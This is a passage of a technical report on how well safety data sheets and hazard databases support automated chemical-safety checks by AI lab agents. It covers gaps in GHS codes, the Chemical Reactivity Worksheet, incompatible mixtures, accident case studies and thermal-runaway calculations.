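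Where these codes exist, they are the best part of the record for a program to use because their wording is fixed. A developer could write one rule that stops any procedure combining an H260 material with water, and another that flags an H272 oxidiser alongside an H225 solvent such as ethanol. These rules would check pairs of materials using only per-substance lookups, and running them would take almost no computing power.

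Such rules can miss the second material, because a reagent list may include water only as part of "10% hydrochloric acid" or as the water held in a hydrated salt. The oxidiser rule would also flag many routine reactions, since chemists often oxidise organic compounds on purpose. The codes cover only a handful of partners, and bases and amines are not among them, so the program has to rely on the free text of the SDS for the rest.

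### What section 10 must contain

Section 10 of the SDS is the place for everything else about stability and reactivity. EU law divides it into six fields.

| Field | What the supplier must describe |
|---|---|
| 10.1 Reactivity | Reactivity hazards, from tests on the product if available, otherwise from data on its chemical family |
| 10.2 Chemical stability | Whether the product is stable in normal storage and handling, and any stabilisers it needs |
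| 10.3 Possibility of hazardous reactions | Whether it may react or polymerise and release pressure or heat, and under what conditions |
| 10.4 Conditions to avoid | Heat, pressure, light, shock, static discharge and similar triggers |
| 10.5 Incompatible materials | Substances or families of substances that could cause an explosion, a release of toxic or flammable material, or excessive heat |
| 10.6 Hazardous decomposition products | Known and reasonably foreseeable products from use, storage, spills and heating |

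The rules are probably more demanding than many users realise. When identifying incompatible materials, suppliers must consider the containers, contaminants and other chemicals that the product might meet during transport, storage and use. This requirement addresses problems like the oil-coated steel that burned through in the 1994 chlorine accident. Suppliers may not leave a field blank, and if they have no information they must say why. Section 2 must also mention hazards that do not qualify for a GHS classification, including weak explosive properties.

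However, a supplier can describe only the uses it anticipates. A solvent manufacturer can foresee storage next to an acid, but not which catalyst a research chemist will dissolve in the solvent.

Suppliers also often fail to follow the rules. The *Safety Data Sheet Compliance Tool*, from Canada's workplace hazard system (WHMIS), lists the most common failures in section 10. Some suppliers omit reactivity information, or write "not available" even when the product's classification provides some. Others wrongly list the products of combustion or thermal breakdown as hazardous decomposition products. Sheets for flammable products sometimes omit heat, sparks or other ignition sources from the conditions to avoid.

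The Canadian tool recommends naming either classes of chemicals or specific substances as incompatible. But one of its model phrases for a base is to avoid storing it with "incompatible materials", without identifying any.

### What audits have found

ECHA's enforcement forum published some of the few field-by-field results for section 10 of safety data sheets in its *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019). The report covers 197 sheets from 12 countries, and inspectors reported on section 10 for about 80 of them. They found problems in 23% of the reactivity fields and 21% of the incompatible-materials fields, usually because information was missing rather than inadequate. The other four fields had problem rates of 11% to 17%. One sheet did not mention that the product could generate chlorine gas.

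The forum was not especially worried about these results, and the results for other sections were worse. For instance, half the sheets had problems with their information on protective equipment. ECHA also warns that the sample may not represent the market.

A 21% failure rate would still matter to an agent checking eight materials. If failures were independent, there would be about a 15% chance (0.79⁸) that all eight sheets had a sound incompatible-materials field. But either sheet for a dangerous pair could carry the warning, and both would be deficient for only about 4% of pairs (0.21²). An agent should therefore check each material's sheet for warnings about every other material.

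Reports on later inspections are less detailed. Inspectors checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets in 28 countries and found 35% non-compliant, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's announcement. ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* reports that sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 often lacked required details, and warns that machine-translated sheets may omit critical hazards.

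The absence of section 10 from that list is mildly reassuring, but these audits mainly test whether a sheet meets the legal requirements. *Evaluation of the completeness and accuracy of 42 safety data sheets* (Hidayat, Andella and Tejamaya, 2021) examined sheets submitted to an Indonesian government database. Each section 10 field was filled in on 88% to 100% of them. The study checked accuracy only for sections 2 and 3, so a sheet that listed the wrong incompatible materials would have passed its check of section 10. A better test, which none of these audits ran, would count how many known dangerous pairs from a reference work appear in the sheets.

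### Matching "strong oxidisers" to a reagent list

Suppose section 10 of a solvent's SDS correctly lists "strong oxidisers" as incompatible, and the agent's reagent list includes nitric acid, sodium hypochlorite solution and 3% hydrogen peroxide. A chemist would recognise all three as oxidisers and be most concerned about the nitric acid. A program searching the reagent list for "strong oxidisers" would find no match, because none of the names contains that phrase.

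To do better, the program needs a table that assigns each reagent to its chemical families. Nitric acid belongs in at least two, acids and oxidisers. The program also needs a way to interpret "strong", because dilute hydrogen peroxide is a household antiseptic and concentrated peroxide can start fires, yet both may appear under the same name and CAS number. Suppliers also use different terms for the same family, such as "oxidising agents", "oxidants" and "oxidizers". Reactive group charts, which sort chemicals into families that react alike, deal with part of this problem.

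EU law explicitly allows suppliers to name families of materials. This is the right choice for human readers, because a list of every individual oxidiser would be too long to read. But in a program, a failed search produces the same result as a search that found no hazard, so the agent will treat both as evidence of safety unless the developer makes the program report which phrases it couldn't interpret.

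Searching hazard records for the GHS codes H270, H271 or H272 identifies oxidising reagents only if the records include those codes.

### The magnesium chlorate record

Magnesium chlorate is a powerful oxidiser. PubChem's *Magnesium chlorate* (2005, last modified December 2024) gives its hazard codes as H302, "Harmful if swallowed", and H332, "Harmful if inhaled", with the signal word "Warning" and the irritant pictogram. The GHS field has no oxidiser code and no mention of fire.

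The description at the top of the same page warns of "a dangerous fire risk when in contact with organic materials or heat". The stability and reactivity section lists the compound's reactive group as "Oxidizing Agents, Strong", with the alerts "Explosive" and "Strong Oxidizing Agent". It also lists organic matter, organic acids and several elements as incompatible. The US transport label is "Oxidizer".

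The page doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that whoever supplied the GHS classification to PubChem had assessed only health effects. GHS works from existing data, so a record with no physical hazard code looks the same whether the substance didn't meet the criteria or nobody applied them.

A tool that requests only the GHS section, as ToolUniverse's does, would return only the two health warnings from this page. An agent planning to combine magnesium chlorate with an organic solvent would learn only that the powder is harmful if swallowed or inhaled. A rule that pairs oxidiser codes with flammable solvents would not trigger either. This is one record and may be unusual, but a tool that also fetched the description and the reactivity section would have caught the hazard without new data or better chemistry.

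### Explosion warnings outside the "Explosives" class

Programs can also miss an explosion warning that is in the GHS field. PubChem's list has explosion warnings in several hazard classes other than explosives.

| GHS class | Codes | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitised explosives | H206, H207, H208 | Explosion risk rises if the desensitising agent is reduced |
| Flammable gases, chemically unstable | H230, H231 | May react explosively even without air |
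| Self-reactive substances; organic peroxides | H240, H241 | Heating may cause an explosion |
| Oxidising liquids and solids, Category 1 | H271 | May cause fire or explosion |
| Gases under pressure | H280 | May explode if heated |
| Chemicals under pressure | H282, H283, H284 | May explode if heated |

The two pressure classes mostly concern containers bursting, but the others concern the chemicals themselves. A tool that looks for the rating "Explosive", such as ChemCrow's ExplosiveCheck, could miss many of these materials. A developer could fix that by checking for the full list of codes.

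The longer list would still miss compounds that explode only under conditions the GHS tests don't cover. Jessica Nichols and two colleagues at Dow Chemical explained in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2025), that the tests mainly address transport, storage and general handling. In the simplest thermal stability test, a technician keeps 50 g of the material at 75 °C for 48 hours. If nothing happens, the material counts as thermally stable, although many laboratory reactions run well above that temperature.

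Nichols and colleagues describe a researcher who wanted to use triallyl phosphate at 160 to 180 °C. Suppliers generally classify the compound as non-hazardous, but a standard handbook of reactive hazards warned that it could explode during distillation and cited a 1950 report of an explosion that shattered the apparatus. When the Dow team heated small sealed samples, the compound decomposed violently after a delay that varied with the sample's age and the empty space in the container. Its SDS was accurate by the GHS criteria, because the compound might well pass a test at 75 °C.

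Many common solvents slowly form explosive peroxides in storage, but GHS has no hazard statement for this. The EU has one, EUH019, but it is a regional addition that a US or PubChem record may lack. The very common solvent dimethyl sulfoxide can decompose explosively, and according to AIChE, its safety data sheets don't usually mention this. Omissions like these can contribute to deaths. According to the Dow paper, the causes CSB listed for the Optima Belle explosion included a safety data sheet that left out known hazards.

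Some suppliers include warnings that GHS does not require. Another researcher at Dow wanted to use a graphene oxide paste that had no reactive hazard classification. On the last page of the SDS, the supplier had added a warning that dry graphene oxide can release a large volume of gas in an explosion-like reaction when heated quickly. A lookup that returned only GHS codes would have missed this warning. The Dow team tested the paste and found that it still reacted, though far less energetically because it was only 10% graphene oxide. The work went ahead because the researcher's equipment was ventilated and could handle the gas.

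## Incompatible combinations and gas evolution

An incompatible combination is two or more materials that react dangerously on contact under the conditions at hand. Household bleach and acid are one example, because acid releases chlorine, a toxic gas, from the hypochlorite in the bleach. Neither product contains chlorine gas before mixing, so neither record includes the GHS hazard statements for chlorine. Suppliers can warn about combinations they foresee, and the label on household bleach tells people not to mix it with acids. The EU's extra codes also cover this case, but they cover few others.

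### How combinations become dangerous

A toxic gas can harm people well outside the building. CSB's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021) also summarises a 2016 accident at MGPI Processing, where a delivery of sulfuric acid went into a tank of sodium hypochlorite by mistake and produced chlorine. Four employees, the delivery driver and more than 140 people from the surrounding community sought medical attention. Chlorine is on both federal lists of regulated chemicals, but its listing didn't bring the plant under either rule because the chlorine was a reaction product. The two starting chemicals are on neither list.

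Other combinations release a flammable gas. Acids react with metals such as zinc and magnesium to release hydrogen, which can ignite at any concentration in air between 4% and 75%. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, so people may not notice it before it explodes.

Mixing an oxidiser with a fuel is dangerous because it puts oxygen in direct contact with the fuel, so the reaction isn't limited by how fast air can arrive, as an ordinary fire is. This is why laboratories tell chemists never to pour nitric acid into a bottle of organic solvent waste. The reaction may start slowly and speed up after someone has capped the bottle.

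Acids and bases can react violently simply because neutralisation releases heat. Quigley, Simmons and colleagues, in *Use and Misuse of Chemical Reactivity Spreadsheets*, describe how adding a solid base to a container of hydrochloric acid could create a pocket of steam at the bottom that throws the liquid out. The records for a strong acid and a strong base both list burns to the skin and eyes, but neither mentions steam. Some other materials react just as violently with water.

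Finally, one material can make another decompose. Hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen, and traces of metals such as iron greatly speed this up. The metal is a catalyst, which the reaction does not use up, so a speck of rust can keep speeding the breakdown until most of the peroxide is gone. Chemists would not list that rust as an ingredient, so looking up each listed ingredient would miss it. Pharmacists sell 3% peroxide as "10 volume" because it can release ten times its own volume of oxygen. The 30% solution common in laboratories can release over a hundred times its volume.

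### Carbon dioxide in a sealed vial

Even a harmless gas is dangerous if it has nowhere to go. Baking soda (sodium bicarbonate) fizzes with citric acid because the two release carbon dioxide. Suppose 0.84 g of bicarbonate, or 10 mmol, reacts completely in a sealed vial at 25 °C, with 20 mL of headspace above the liquid. Each unit of bicarbonate releases one molecule of carbon dioxide, so the ideal gas law gives the added pressure:

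P = nRT/V = (0.010 mol × 0.0831 L·bar/(mol·K) × 298 K) / 0.020 L ≈ 12 bar

That is about five times the pressure in a car tyre, more than an ordinary screw-cap vial is built to hold. In an open beaker, the same reaction would harmlessly release a quarter of a litre of gas.

The calculation slightly overstates the danger, because some of the carbon dioxide dissolves. With 10 mL of water in the vial, the pressure would eventually settle at just under 9 bar. But gas can form faster than it dissolves, so the peak could be higher.

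The 12 bar pressure depends on the amount of bicarbonate, the size of the headspace, the temperature and whether the cap is closed, so neither the bicarbonate record nor the acid record contains it. Doubling the headspace halves the pressure. A program given the whole procedure and the fact that the two ingredients produce a gas could find the pressure with a one-line calculation.

### How the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet works

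The best-known tool for checking whether two chemicals react dangerously is the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW), a free program that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced in 1998. Its developers could not assess every pair of chemicals separately. Johnson and Farr estimate in *CRW 2.0* that a database of just over 6,000 chemicals contains up to 18 million pairs, many with little or no published information. The program therefore sorts chemicals into reactive groups, whose members share a structural feature and so should react alike. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* lists 68 groups, which form only 2,278 pairs.

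The user picks chemicals from the database, and the program finds the group or groups each belongs to. For each pair of chemicals, it then looks up their groups in a matrix, a table with one cell for each pair of groups. If one chemical belongs to two groups and the other to three, the program checks six cells. It produces a chart of the chemical pairs with standard statements, such as "Heat generated by chemical reaction causes pressurization", and lists any gases the reaction might release.

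Bleach and hydrochloric acid fall under the cell for strong acids and oxidising agents. Johnson and Farr reproduce its documentation, which includes a warning that hydrochloric acid reacts with oxidising agents to produce chlorine, with a citation to the literature. Looking up each substance separately would not bring up this cell, because it applies only to the combination.

Johnson and Farr also explain how they revised the matrix for version 2.0. They chose four to ten simple compounds to represent each group and searched the literature for hazardous reactions between them, but did no laboratory work. They counted only reactions of two compounds below 100 °C and 3 atmospheres, with no other compound as a catalyst. Two documented reactions were usually enough to mark a pair of groups as hazardous. When they finished, 297 of the 540 hazardous pairs had at least one citation, and they kept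 most of the others as a precaution.

The idea is older than the program. A 1980 manual for EPA sorted about 1,650 substances into 41 groups, and users looked up one pair at a time on a printed chart. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, took over the program with version 4.0 in 2016. The newest version listed in AIChE's *Development History* is 4.0.3, from June 2019. NOAA (2013) reported that the program covered 5,200 chemicals, while AIChE's *Can we have Reactive Interactions?* says it covers more than 6,000. By either count, it covers most common reagents but few of the compounds that a research laboratory makes for the first time.

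### Missed hazards and false alarms

NOAA's fact sheet *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet* describes two limits of the program of the same name. The program handles only two chemicals at a time, so for three chemicals it makes three separate predictions and none for the full mixture. It also does not predict catalytic interactions, so it may miss decompositions like that of hydrogen peroxide.

Johnson and Farr add that the program gives no figures for heat or reaction rate. For the bicarbonate vial, it could at most warn of gas and pressure, but could not give the 12 bar figure. It also doesn't generally predict a reaction's products, so it can't check whether a product would react with something else in the flask. The 100 °C cut-off suits the program's original purpose of dealing with spills and storage, but many laboratory reactions run hotter.

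The predictions also depend on each chemical being in the right group. According to AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2*, reviewers found 17 chemicals grouped as mild reducing agents that belonged with the strong ones, so the program had failed to predict some known hazards. Until 2009, the reactivity assessments for 188 records of solutions and other wet materials also left out the water.

Some chemicals don't fit a single group. As Quigley and colleagues point out, sulfuric acid acts as an oxidising acid only under some conditions, and it stops reacting dangerously with water once it is dilute enough. Names can also mislead. Acetonitrile, a common solvent, is also called methyl cyanide, so a careless user might put it with the cyanides, and a language model that assigned groups by name could make the same mistake.

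The program also raises many false alarms. Johnson and Farr preferred a false alarm to a missed hazard, so they accept that version 2.0 would still have a high false-positive rate. Quigley and colleagues found that the program predicted a possible fire from hydrochloric acid and calcium hydroxide, although nothing in that mixture can burn. But they also found that it predicted only heat for a pair of acids that gives off a highly toxic gas. So although the matrix is deliberately cautious, the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a pair is safe.

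Lab agents would also trigger alarms that are correct but not very useful. The program is mainly for predicting what happens when chemicals mix by accident, but a synthesis needs at least two materials that react, so the matrix will often flag the reaction the chemist wants.

### How many pairs are incompatible?

A study of US freight trains gives a rough idea of how often a compatibility check would flag an incompatible pair. In *Hazardous Materials Car Placement in a Train Consist*, Thompson, Zamejc and Ahlbeck (1992) took the 101 hazardous commodities that railroads carried in the largest volumes, added fuming nitric acid, and assessed every pair. They judged 1,210 of the 5,151 pairs (23%) incompatible. Most of these involved mineral acids or caustics (strong bases).

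At that rate, six or seven of the 28 pairs in an eight-material procedure would be incompatible. The real number could be higher, because chemists choose many reagents for their reactivity, or lower, because a typical procedure also includes solvents and salts that react with very little. Either way, an agent that stopped at every flagged pair would probably stop during most procedures.

Thompson and colleagues also noted that no accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US rail accidents, had cited the mixing of hazardous materials as a specific problem. Incompatible cargoes can mix only if at least two cars leak close to each other, and the researchers calculated that 40 metres between the cars after a derailment would be enough to prevent mixing. Under AIChE's guidance on compatibility charts, the user first establishes which materials would react,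 and only later considers whether the safeguards are good enough to keep them apart.

A compatibility matrix can show that two chemicals are incompatible, but somebody has to know that they might come into contact, which can be harder to determine in a laboratory.

### The AB Specialty Silicones explosion

AB Specialty Silicones made silicone products in Waukegan, Illinois. On 2 May 2019, its operators started the first of two consecutive batches of a waterproofing emulsion. The main ingredient was XL 10, a silicone polymer in which some hydrogen atoms are attached directly to silicon. These silicon-hydrogen bonds can react with water to release hydrogen gas. The reaction is very slow with water alone, but a strong base catalyses it.

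When the first batch was nearly finished, the quality-control department twice found its pH too low and had the operators add a 10% solution of potassium hydroxide, a strong base. Nothing went wrong, and later experiments described in CSB's report suggest why. When technicians added the base later in the recipe, after more water had gone in, they saw no reaction, apparently because the water had diluted the base.

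The operators probably left two or three partly used drums of potassium hydroxide solution near the tank in case the second batch needed it. The solution and XL 10 came in nearly identical blue 55-gallon drums. With the caps off, workers could tell them apart only by the small print on a label. On the evening of 3 May, an operator with nearly two years' experience started the second batch by adding XL 10 and a surfactant. CSB concluded that the operator also added the potassium hydroxide solution, probably mistaking it for XL 10.

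The tank foamed over and a fog spread through the building. The operator told colleagues that the tank was mixing the first two ingredients, apparently unaware that anything else had gone in. Nobody realised that the tank was releasing hydrogen. Instead of evacuating, a supervisor sent one worker to open a garage door and another to switch on the exhaust fans. At about 9:35 pm, before either had finished, the hydrogen ignited. The explosion killed four employees, injured another and destroyed the production building.

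Investigators estimated from the damage that the cloud contained 41 to 42 pounds (about 19 kg) of hydrogen. That much hydrogen fills roughly 230 cubic metres at room temperature and could make more than 5,000 cubic metres of air flammable. A separate calculation from the quantities of chemicals gave a maximum of about 45 pounds, with water as the limiting ingredient. Nearly 90% of that water came from the potassium hydroxide solution. The wrong drum therefore supplied both the catalyst and most of the water, but a lookup for "potassium hydroxide" would have described only the base.

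The hazard was well known. The company's safety data sheet for XL 10 warned that contact with water, acids or bases releases flammable hydrogen, and the batch ticket, which listed the ingredients and steps, carried a similar warning. When CSB entered a siloxane (the chemical family of XL 10) and potassium hydroxide into the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, the program predicted that they were incompatible and could produce hydrogen. The program does not generally predict catalysed reactions. It probably predicted this one because the literature already documented the danger of combining these two chemical groups.

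An agent checking the batch ticket probably would not have prevented the accident. The ticket did not list potassium hydroxide, because the operators added it only if a finished batch needed adjusting. The warning about XL 10 would not have been decisive either, because the normal recipe also called for water and acetic acid, both of which the data sheet warned against, and a small-scale test of the recipe's early steps produced no visible gas. A check that stopped work whenever XL 10 met water or an acid would have stopped every ordinary batch.

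CSB concluded that a batch ticket must list every chemical that workers could add. It also found that the company had never done a thorough hazard analysis of the process, although the company's own investigation of a 2014 drum explosion had identified this as a contributing factor. The company relied mainly on a rule requiring two employees to check and initial each addition. It had written the rule down after a near miss with two other look-alike drums in March 2019, and had trained the evening shift in it about two weeks before the explosion. Two gas detectors on trial in another part of the building had failed, probably because of silicone exposure, and the company had not replaced them.

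The investigators could not establish how much each failure contributed, because the operator died and nobody recovered the ticket. Their advice to other companies includes storing incompatible materials in different-looking containers and separate areas, and scanning bar codes before mixing.

### Unplanned mixing in automated laboratories

Scanning bar codes would suit an automated laboratory, since a robot can read a code before every addition, but it wouldn't prevent materials from mixing inside the equipment. Automated systems often run successive procedures through the same pumps, tubing and waste bottles, and each run can leave residue behind. An ingredient-by-ingredient check misses this residue because it isn't on the new procedure's list.

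A shared waste bottle can combine chemicals from procedures that are each safe alone. Suppose one procedure ends by disinfecting the tubing with bleach, and the next ends by rinsing it with dilute acid. Checking every pair of ingredients within each procedure would find nothing wrong, but if both drain into the same bottle, the bleach and acid can produce chlorine gas.

The number of unchecked pairs grows quickly when procedures share a waste bottle. If five procedures use eight materials each, with no overlap, a pairwise check of each procedure covers 28 pairs, or 140 in total. But the bottle may receive all 40 materials, which form 780 pairs, so 640 pairs go unchecked. Many of the materials will have reacted or become very dilute before they reach the bottle, which removes some hazards, but the reactions also add unlisted products.

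EPA's *A Method for Determining the Compatibility of Chemical Mixtures* (1980), the worksheet's printed predecessor, shows some of the hazards to expect when people mix chemical wastes. It cautions that no chart can be definitive, because thousands of compounds might be involved.

Waste also stays in the bottle much longer than a reaction stays in a flask, so slow reactions have time to become hazardous. If each run sent 10 mmol of carbon dioxide into a sealed bottle with a litre of headspace, the pressure would rise by a quarter of a bar per run, or 5 bar after twenty runs overnight. A vented cap prevents this, but the gas then escapes into the room unless the bottle is in a fume hood.

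Tubing holds less liquid, but a metre of it with a 1 mm bore still holds about 0.8 mL. That is negligible in a litre flask but could nearly double the volume of a 1 mL experiment. If the leftover liquid contains a catalyst, even a small fraction of it may be enough to cause trouble.

Rinsing removes most of the residue but introduces another material, the rinse liquid. The instrument's settings often determine which liquid is used, in which case it doesn't appear in the procedure the agent wrote. A rule that keeps water away from H260 materials would not be triggered if the only water came from the previous rinse.

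Equipment can also react with what passes through it. According to AIChE's *CRW Overview*, version 4 of the worksheet has one module on common container, pipe and valve materials and another on spill-cleanup absorbents. An agent could use both, but only if it had information on what its tubing and seals were made of.

OSHA's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards* advises employers to determine first which chemicals are in the workplace and then which of them react with other materials. A lab agent that starts from its own ingredient list has completed only part of the first step. To complete it, the agent would also need a log of what each bottle and length of tubing had held since it was last cleaned.

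## Reaction heat, thermal runaway and scale

Even with a complete log of what a flask and its tubing had held, an agent would know only which materials can meet. Many reactions that chemists run on purpose are dangerous because of the heat they release, which depends on the whole reaction, not on any one ingredient. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission for safety, says that adding hydrogen to a nitroaromatic compound typically releases about 560 kJ per mole, while decomposition of a nitro group typically releases about 400 kJ per mole. A compound's record can't give a single value for reaction heat, because the heat depends on what the compound turns into.

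Section 10 of a safety data sheet may warn that a material can react and release heat, but it rarely gives how much. Chemists can often calculate the amount from heats of formation, which are properties of single substances, by comparing the total for the products with the total for the starting materials. But hazard records don't normally include heats of formation, and the calculation also needs a balanced equation with the right products, which a list of ingredients doesn't provide.

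### Adiabatic temperature rise

The adiabatic temperature rise is how much a reacting mixture would warm if all the reaction heat stayed in it:

ΔT_ad = c × Q / c_p

Here c is the concentration of the reactant that runs out first, in moles per kilogram of mixture, Q is the heat released per mole, and c_p is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A mixture with 2 mol/kg of reactant, a reaction heat of 150 kJ/mol and a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K) would warm by 2 × 150 / 2 = 150 K. Diluting the mixture tenfold with more solvent would reduce the rise to 15 K. The ingredients are the same in both cases, so a per-substance lookup returns identical records.

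The choice of solvent also matters because organic liquids mostly have heat capacities of 1.6 to 2.0 kJ/(kg K), while water's is 4.2. The 300 kJ per kilogram that warms the organic mixture by 150 K would warm a mostly aqueous one by about 71 K.

In the lecture *Thermal Process Safety* (2020), Francis Stoessel, a process-safety specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD, uses the temperature rise to judge how severe a runaway would be. He rates a rise above 200 K as high severity and 50 to 200 K as medium. A rise below 50 K is low severity if the reaction builds up no pressure. By that standard, the tenfold dilution lowers the severity from medium to low.

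The calculation covers only the intended reaction. *Pilot Plant Reactive Chemistry Incidents* (Hendershot and Ness, 2005) recommends adding the calculated temperature rise to the starting temperature and comparing the result with the mixture's boiling point. If the final temperature is higher than the boiling point, the reaction can generate pressure in a closed vessel. The paper also recommends checking whether anything in the mixture decomposes at that temperature, because decomposition often releases far more heat than the intended reaction. ESCIS gives typical values of 100 kJ/kg for a reaction and 2,000 kJ/kg for a highly energetic decomposition, which correspond to temperature rises of about 50 K and 1,000 K.

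### Accumulation and the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction

If a chemist puts all the reactants in the vessel at the start, the whole adiabatic temperature rise can occur as soon as cooling fails. The danger is lower if the chemist adds one reactant slowly and it reacts as fast as it arrives. Any unreacted portion accumulates in the vessel and will keep releasing heat after the feed stops. The accumulated fraction is close to 0 if the reaction keeps pace with the feed and 1 if everything goes in at once.

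The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) is the temperature the mixture would reach if cooling failed at the worst moment and the feed stopped immediately:

MTSR = process temperature + accumulated fraction × ΔT_ad

Stoessel works through a reaction in 2,500 kg of an acetone-based mixture at 40 °C, with an adiabatic temperature rise of 135 K. Operators add one reactant over two hours, and at most 30% of it accumulates unreacted. The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) is therefore 40 + 0.30 × 135, or about 81 °C. If they added the reactant all at once, the MTSR would be 40 + 135 = 175 °C.

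Accumulation can also result from an unnoticed fault. ESCIS describes a polymerisation in which operators were supposed to feed in acrylic acid and an initiator (the compound that starts the reaction) at the same time. A pump or inlet fault held back the initiator, so 80% of the acid mixture went in with only 10% of the initiator. A little more initiator then set off the accumulated acid. The mixture forced its way out through the vessel's gaskets, even though the safety valves had opened.

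Lowering the temperature can also increase the hazard, because a colder reaction is slower and leaves more material unreacted. If the acetone reaction ran at 20 °C and accumulation rose to 70%, the MTSR would be about 115 °C instead of 81 °C. An agent that chose a colder bath as a precaution but kept the same addition rate could make a cooling failure worse.

### Time to maximum rate

The MTSR indicates how hot the intended reaction could make the mixture, but not how long anyone would have to respond if it then began to decompose. For that, engineers estimate the time to maximum rate under adiabatic conditions (TMR_ad), which is how long a runaway takes to reach its fastest point if no heat escapes:

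TMR_ad = c_p × R × T² / (q × E_a)

T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat output at that temperature in watts per kilogram, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K). E_a, the activation energy, measures how strongly the reaction speeds up as it warms. For a mixture with a heat capacity of 2,000 J/(kg K), starting at 373 K (100 °C) with an output of 10 W/kg and an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol:

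TMR_ad = (2,000 × 8.314 × 373²) / (10 × 100,000) ≈ 2,300 seconds, or about 39 minutes

An output of 10 W/kg initially warms this mixture by only 0.3 °C a minute, so a chemist glancing at the thermometer might not be alarmed. If the output at 100 °C were 1 W/kg, the time would be 6.4 hours. ESCIS calculates that this slower reaction would take 56 hours from 75 °C and 490 hours from 53 °C.

Stoessel uses the TMR_ad to judge how likely a runaway is, since people with longer to act are more likely to prevent it. He rates the probability as low at 24 hours or more and high at 8 hours or less. However, the time available to stop a runaway is shorter than the TMR_ad. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* describes a "time of no return", after which the reactor would be impossible to cool even if the cooling system started working again.

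The formula ignores that reactants run out, which makes little difference when the adiabatic rise is large. Unreliable inputs are a bigger problem. ESCIS warns that measurement errors, variations in material quality and especially catalytic impurities can affect the result as much as a temperature change of several tens of degrees. The formula can also mislead for autocatalytic reactions, which can speed up over time even at a constant temperature, so a low heat output at the start is little reassurance.

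### Stoessel's criticality classes

Stoessel's criticality classes combine these quantities by putting four temperatures in order: the process temperature, the MTSR, TD24 and the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT). TD24 is the temperature at which the TMR_ad of the decomposition is 24 hours, and it serves as a practical limit for thermal stability. The MTT is the boiling point in an open vessel, or the temperature at which the pressure reaches the vessel's limit in a closed one.

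| Class | Temperatures, lowest first | After a cooling failure | Stoessel's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The mixture neither boils nor decomposes quickly | No special measures |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but further heating would cause decomposition before boiling | No special measures |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture reaches its boiling point or pressure limit | Technical safeguards |
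| 4 | Process, MTT, TD24, MTSR | It could decompose, but boiling may hold the temperature down first | Technical safeguards |
| 5 | Process, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | It can decompose before boiling or pressure relief takes effect | Redesign or emergency measures |

The acetone reaction is in class 3 because its MTSR (81 °C) is above acetone's boiling point (56 °C) but below TD24 (130 °C). It falls into different classes when run in other ways. Suppose it is run in a closed reactor, where the mixture would reach the pressure limit at 140 °C.

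| | Reactant added over two hours (MTSR 81 °C) | Reactant added all at once (MTSR 175 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Open reactor (MTT 56 °C) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| Closed reactor (MTT 140 °C) | Class 2 | Class 5 |

The same ingredients in the same amounts thus fall into four of the five classes, from "no special measures" to "redesign". Section 9 of the SDS gives the solvent's boiling point, which helps determine the MTT for an open vessel. But the process temperature comes from the procedure, calculating the MTSR requires the reaction heat and the accumulation, and finding TD24 normally requires tests on the reaction mixture.

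The class is a starting point for choosing safeguards. Stoessel calculates that a cooling failure in the open reactor, with slow addition, could boil off 203 kg of acetone, enough to make about 5,900 cubic metres of air flammable. The reactor's condenser can remove 250 kW, more than the 200 kW the reaction would produce at the boiling point, so it should be able to recover the vapour. However, ESCIS warns that a fault that stops the reactor's cooling may also stop the condenser's.

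### Semenov's balance

Whether a reaction runs away depends on the balance between heat production and heat loss, which the Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov analysed in the late 1920s. Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature, typically doubling or tripling for every 10 °C. Heat loss rises only roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

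Suppose a mixture produces 5 W/kg of heat at 20 °C, and this output doubles with every 10 °C rise. The coolant is at 20 °C, and the vessel loses 1 W/kg for each degree the mixture is above the coolant.

| Mixture temperature | Heat produced | Heat lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 5 W/kg | 0 W/kg |
| 30 °C | 10 W/kg | 10 W/kg |
| 35 °C | 14 W/kg | 15 W/kg |
| 40 °C | 20 W/kg | 20 W/kg |
| 50 °C | 40 W/kg | 30 W/kg |
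| 60 °C | 80 W/kg | 40 W/kg |

The mixture warms to 30 °C and stays there. If something heats it to 35 °C, it loses heat faster than the reaction produces it and cools back down. Above 40 °C, the reaction produces more heat than the mixture loses, and the excess grows with every degree, so the temperature keeps climbing until the reactants run low.

With coolant at 25 °C instead, every figure in the last column falls by 5 W/kg. Heat production then exceeds heat loss at every temperature, so the mixture cannot reach a steady temperature. A 5 °C rise in cooling water temperature, which could happen between winter and summer, is enough to turn a stable process into a runaway.

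Manufacturers often run reactions at the upper balance point because reactions at the lower one can be too slow to be worthwhile. ESCIS explains that a control system then has to keep adjusting the cooling or the feed to hold the temperature there. If the cooling fails, the reaction is already at the temperature where a runaway begins.

### Surface area and volume

A reaction mixture produces heat throughout its volume, but the vessel loses heat through its surface. Making a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall gives it a hundred times the surface and a thousand times the volume, so each litre has a tenth as much surface. Volume increases a thousandfold from a 0.1 mL well in a screening plate to a 100 mL flask, as it does from a one-litre flask to a one-cubic-metre reactor.

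In the example above, the larger vessel would lose 0.1 W/kg for each degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant, instead of 1 W/kg. To remove the 10 W/kg that the mixture produces at 30 °C, it would need coolant at −70 °C, 100 °C colder than the mixture. A chemist who ran the small version would have seen the mixture warm by 10 °C and then stop warming.

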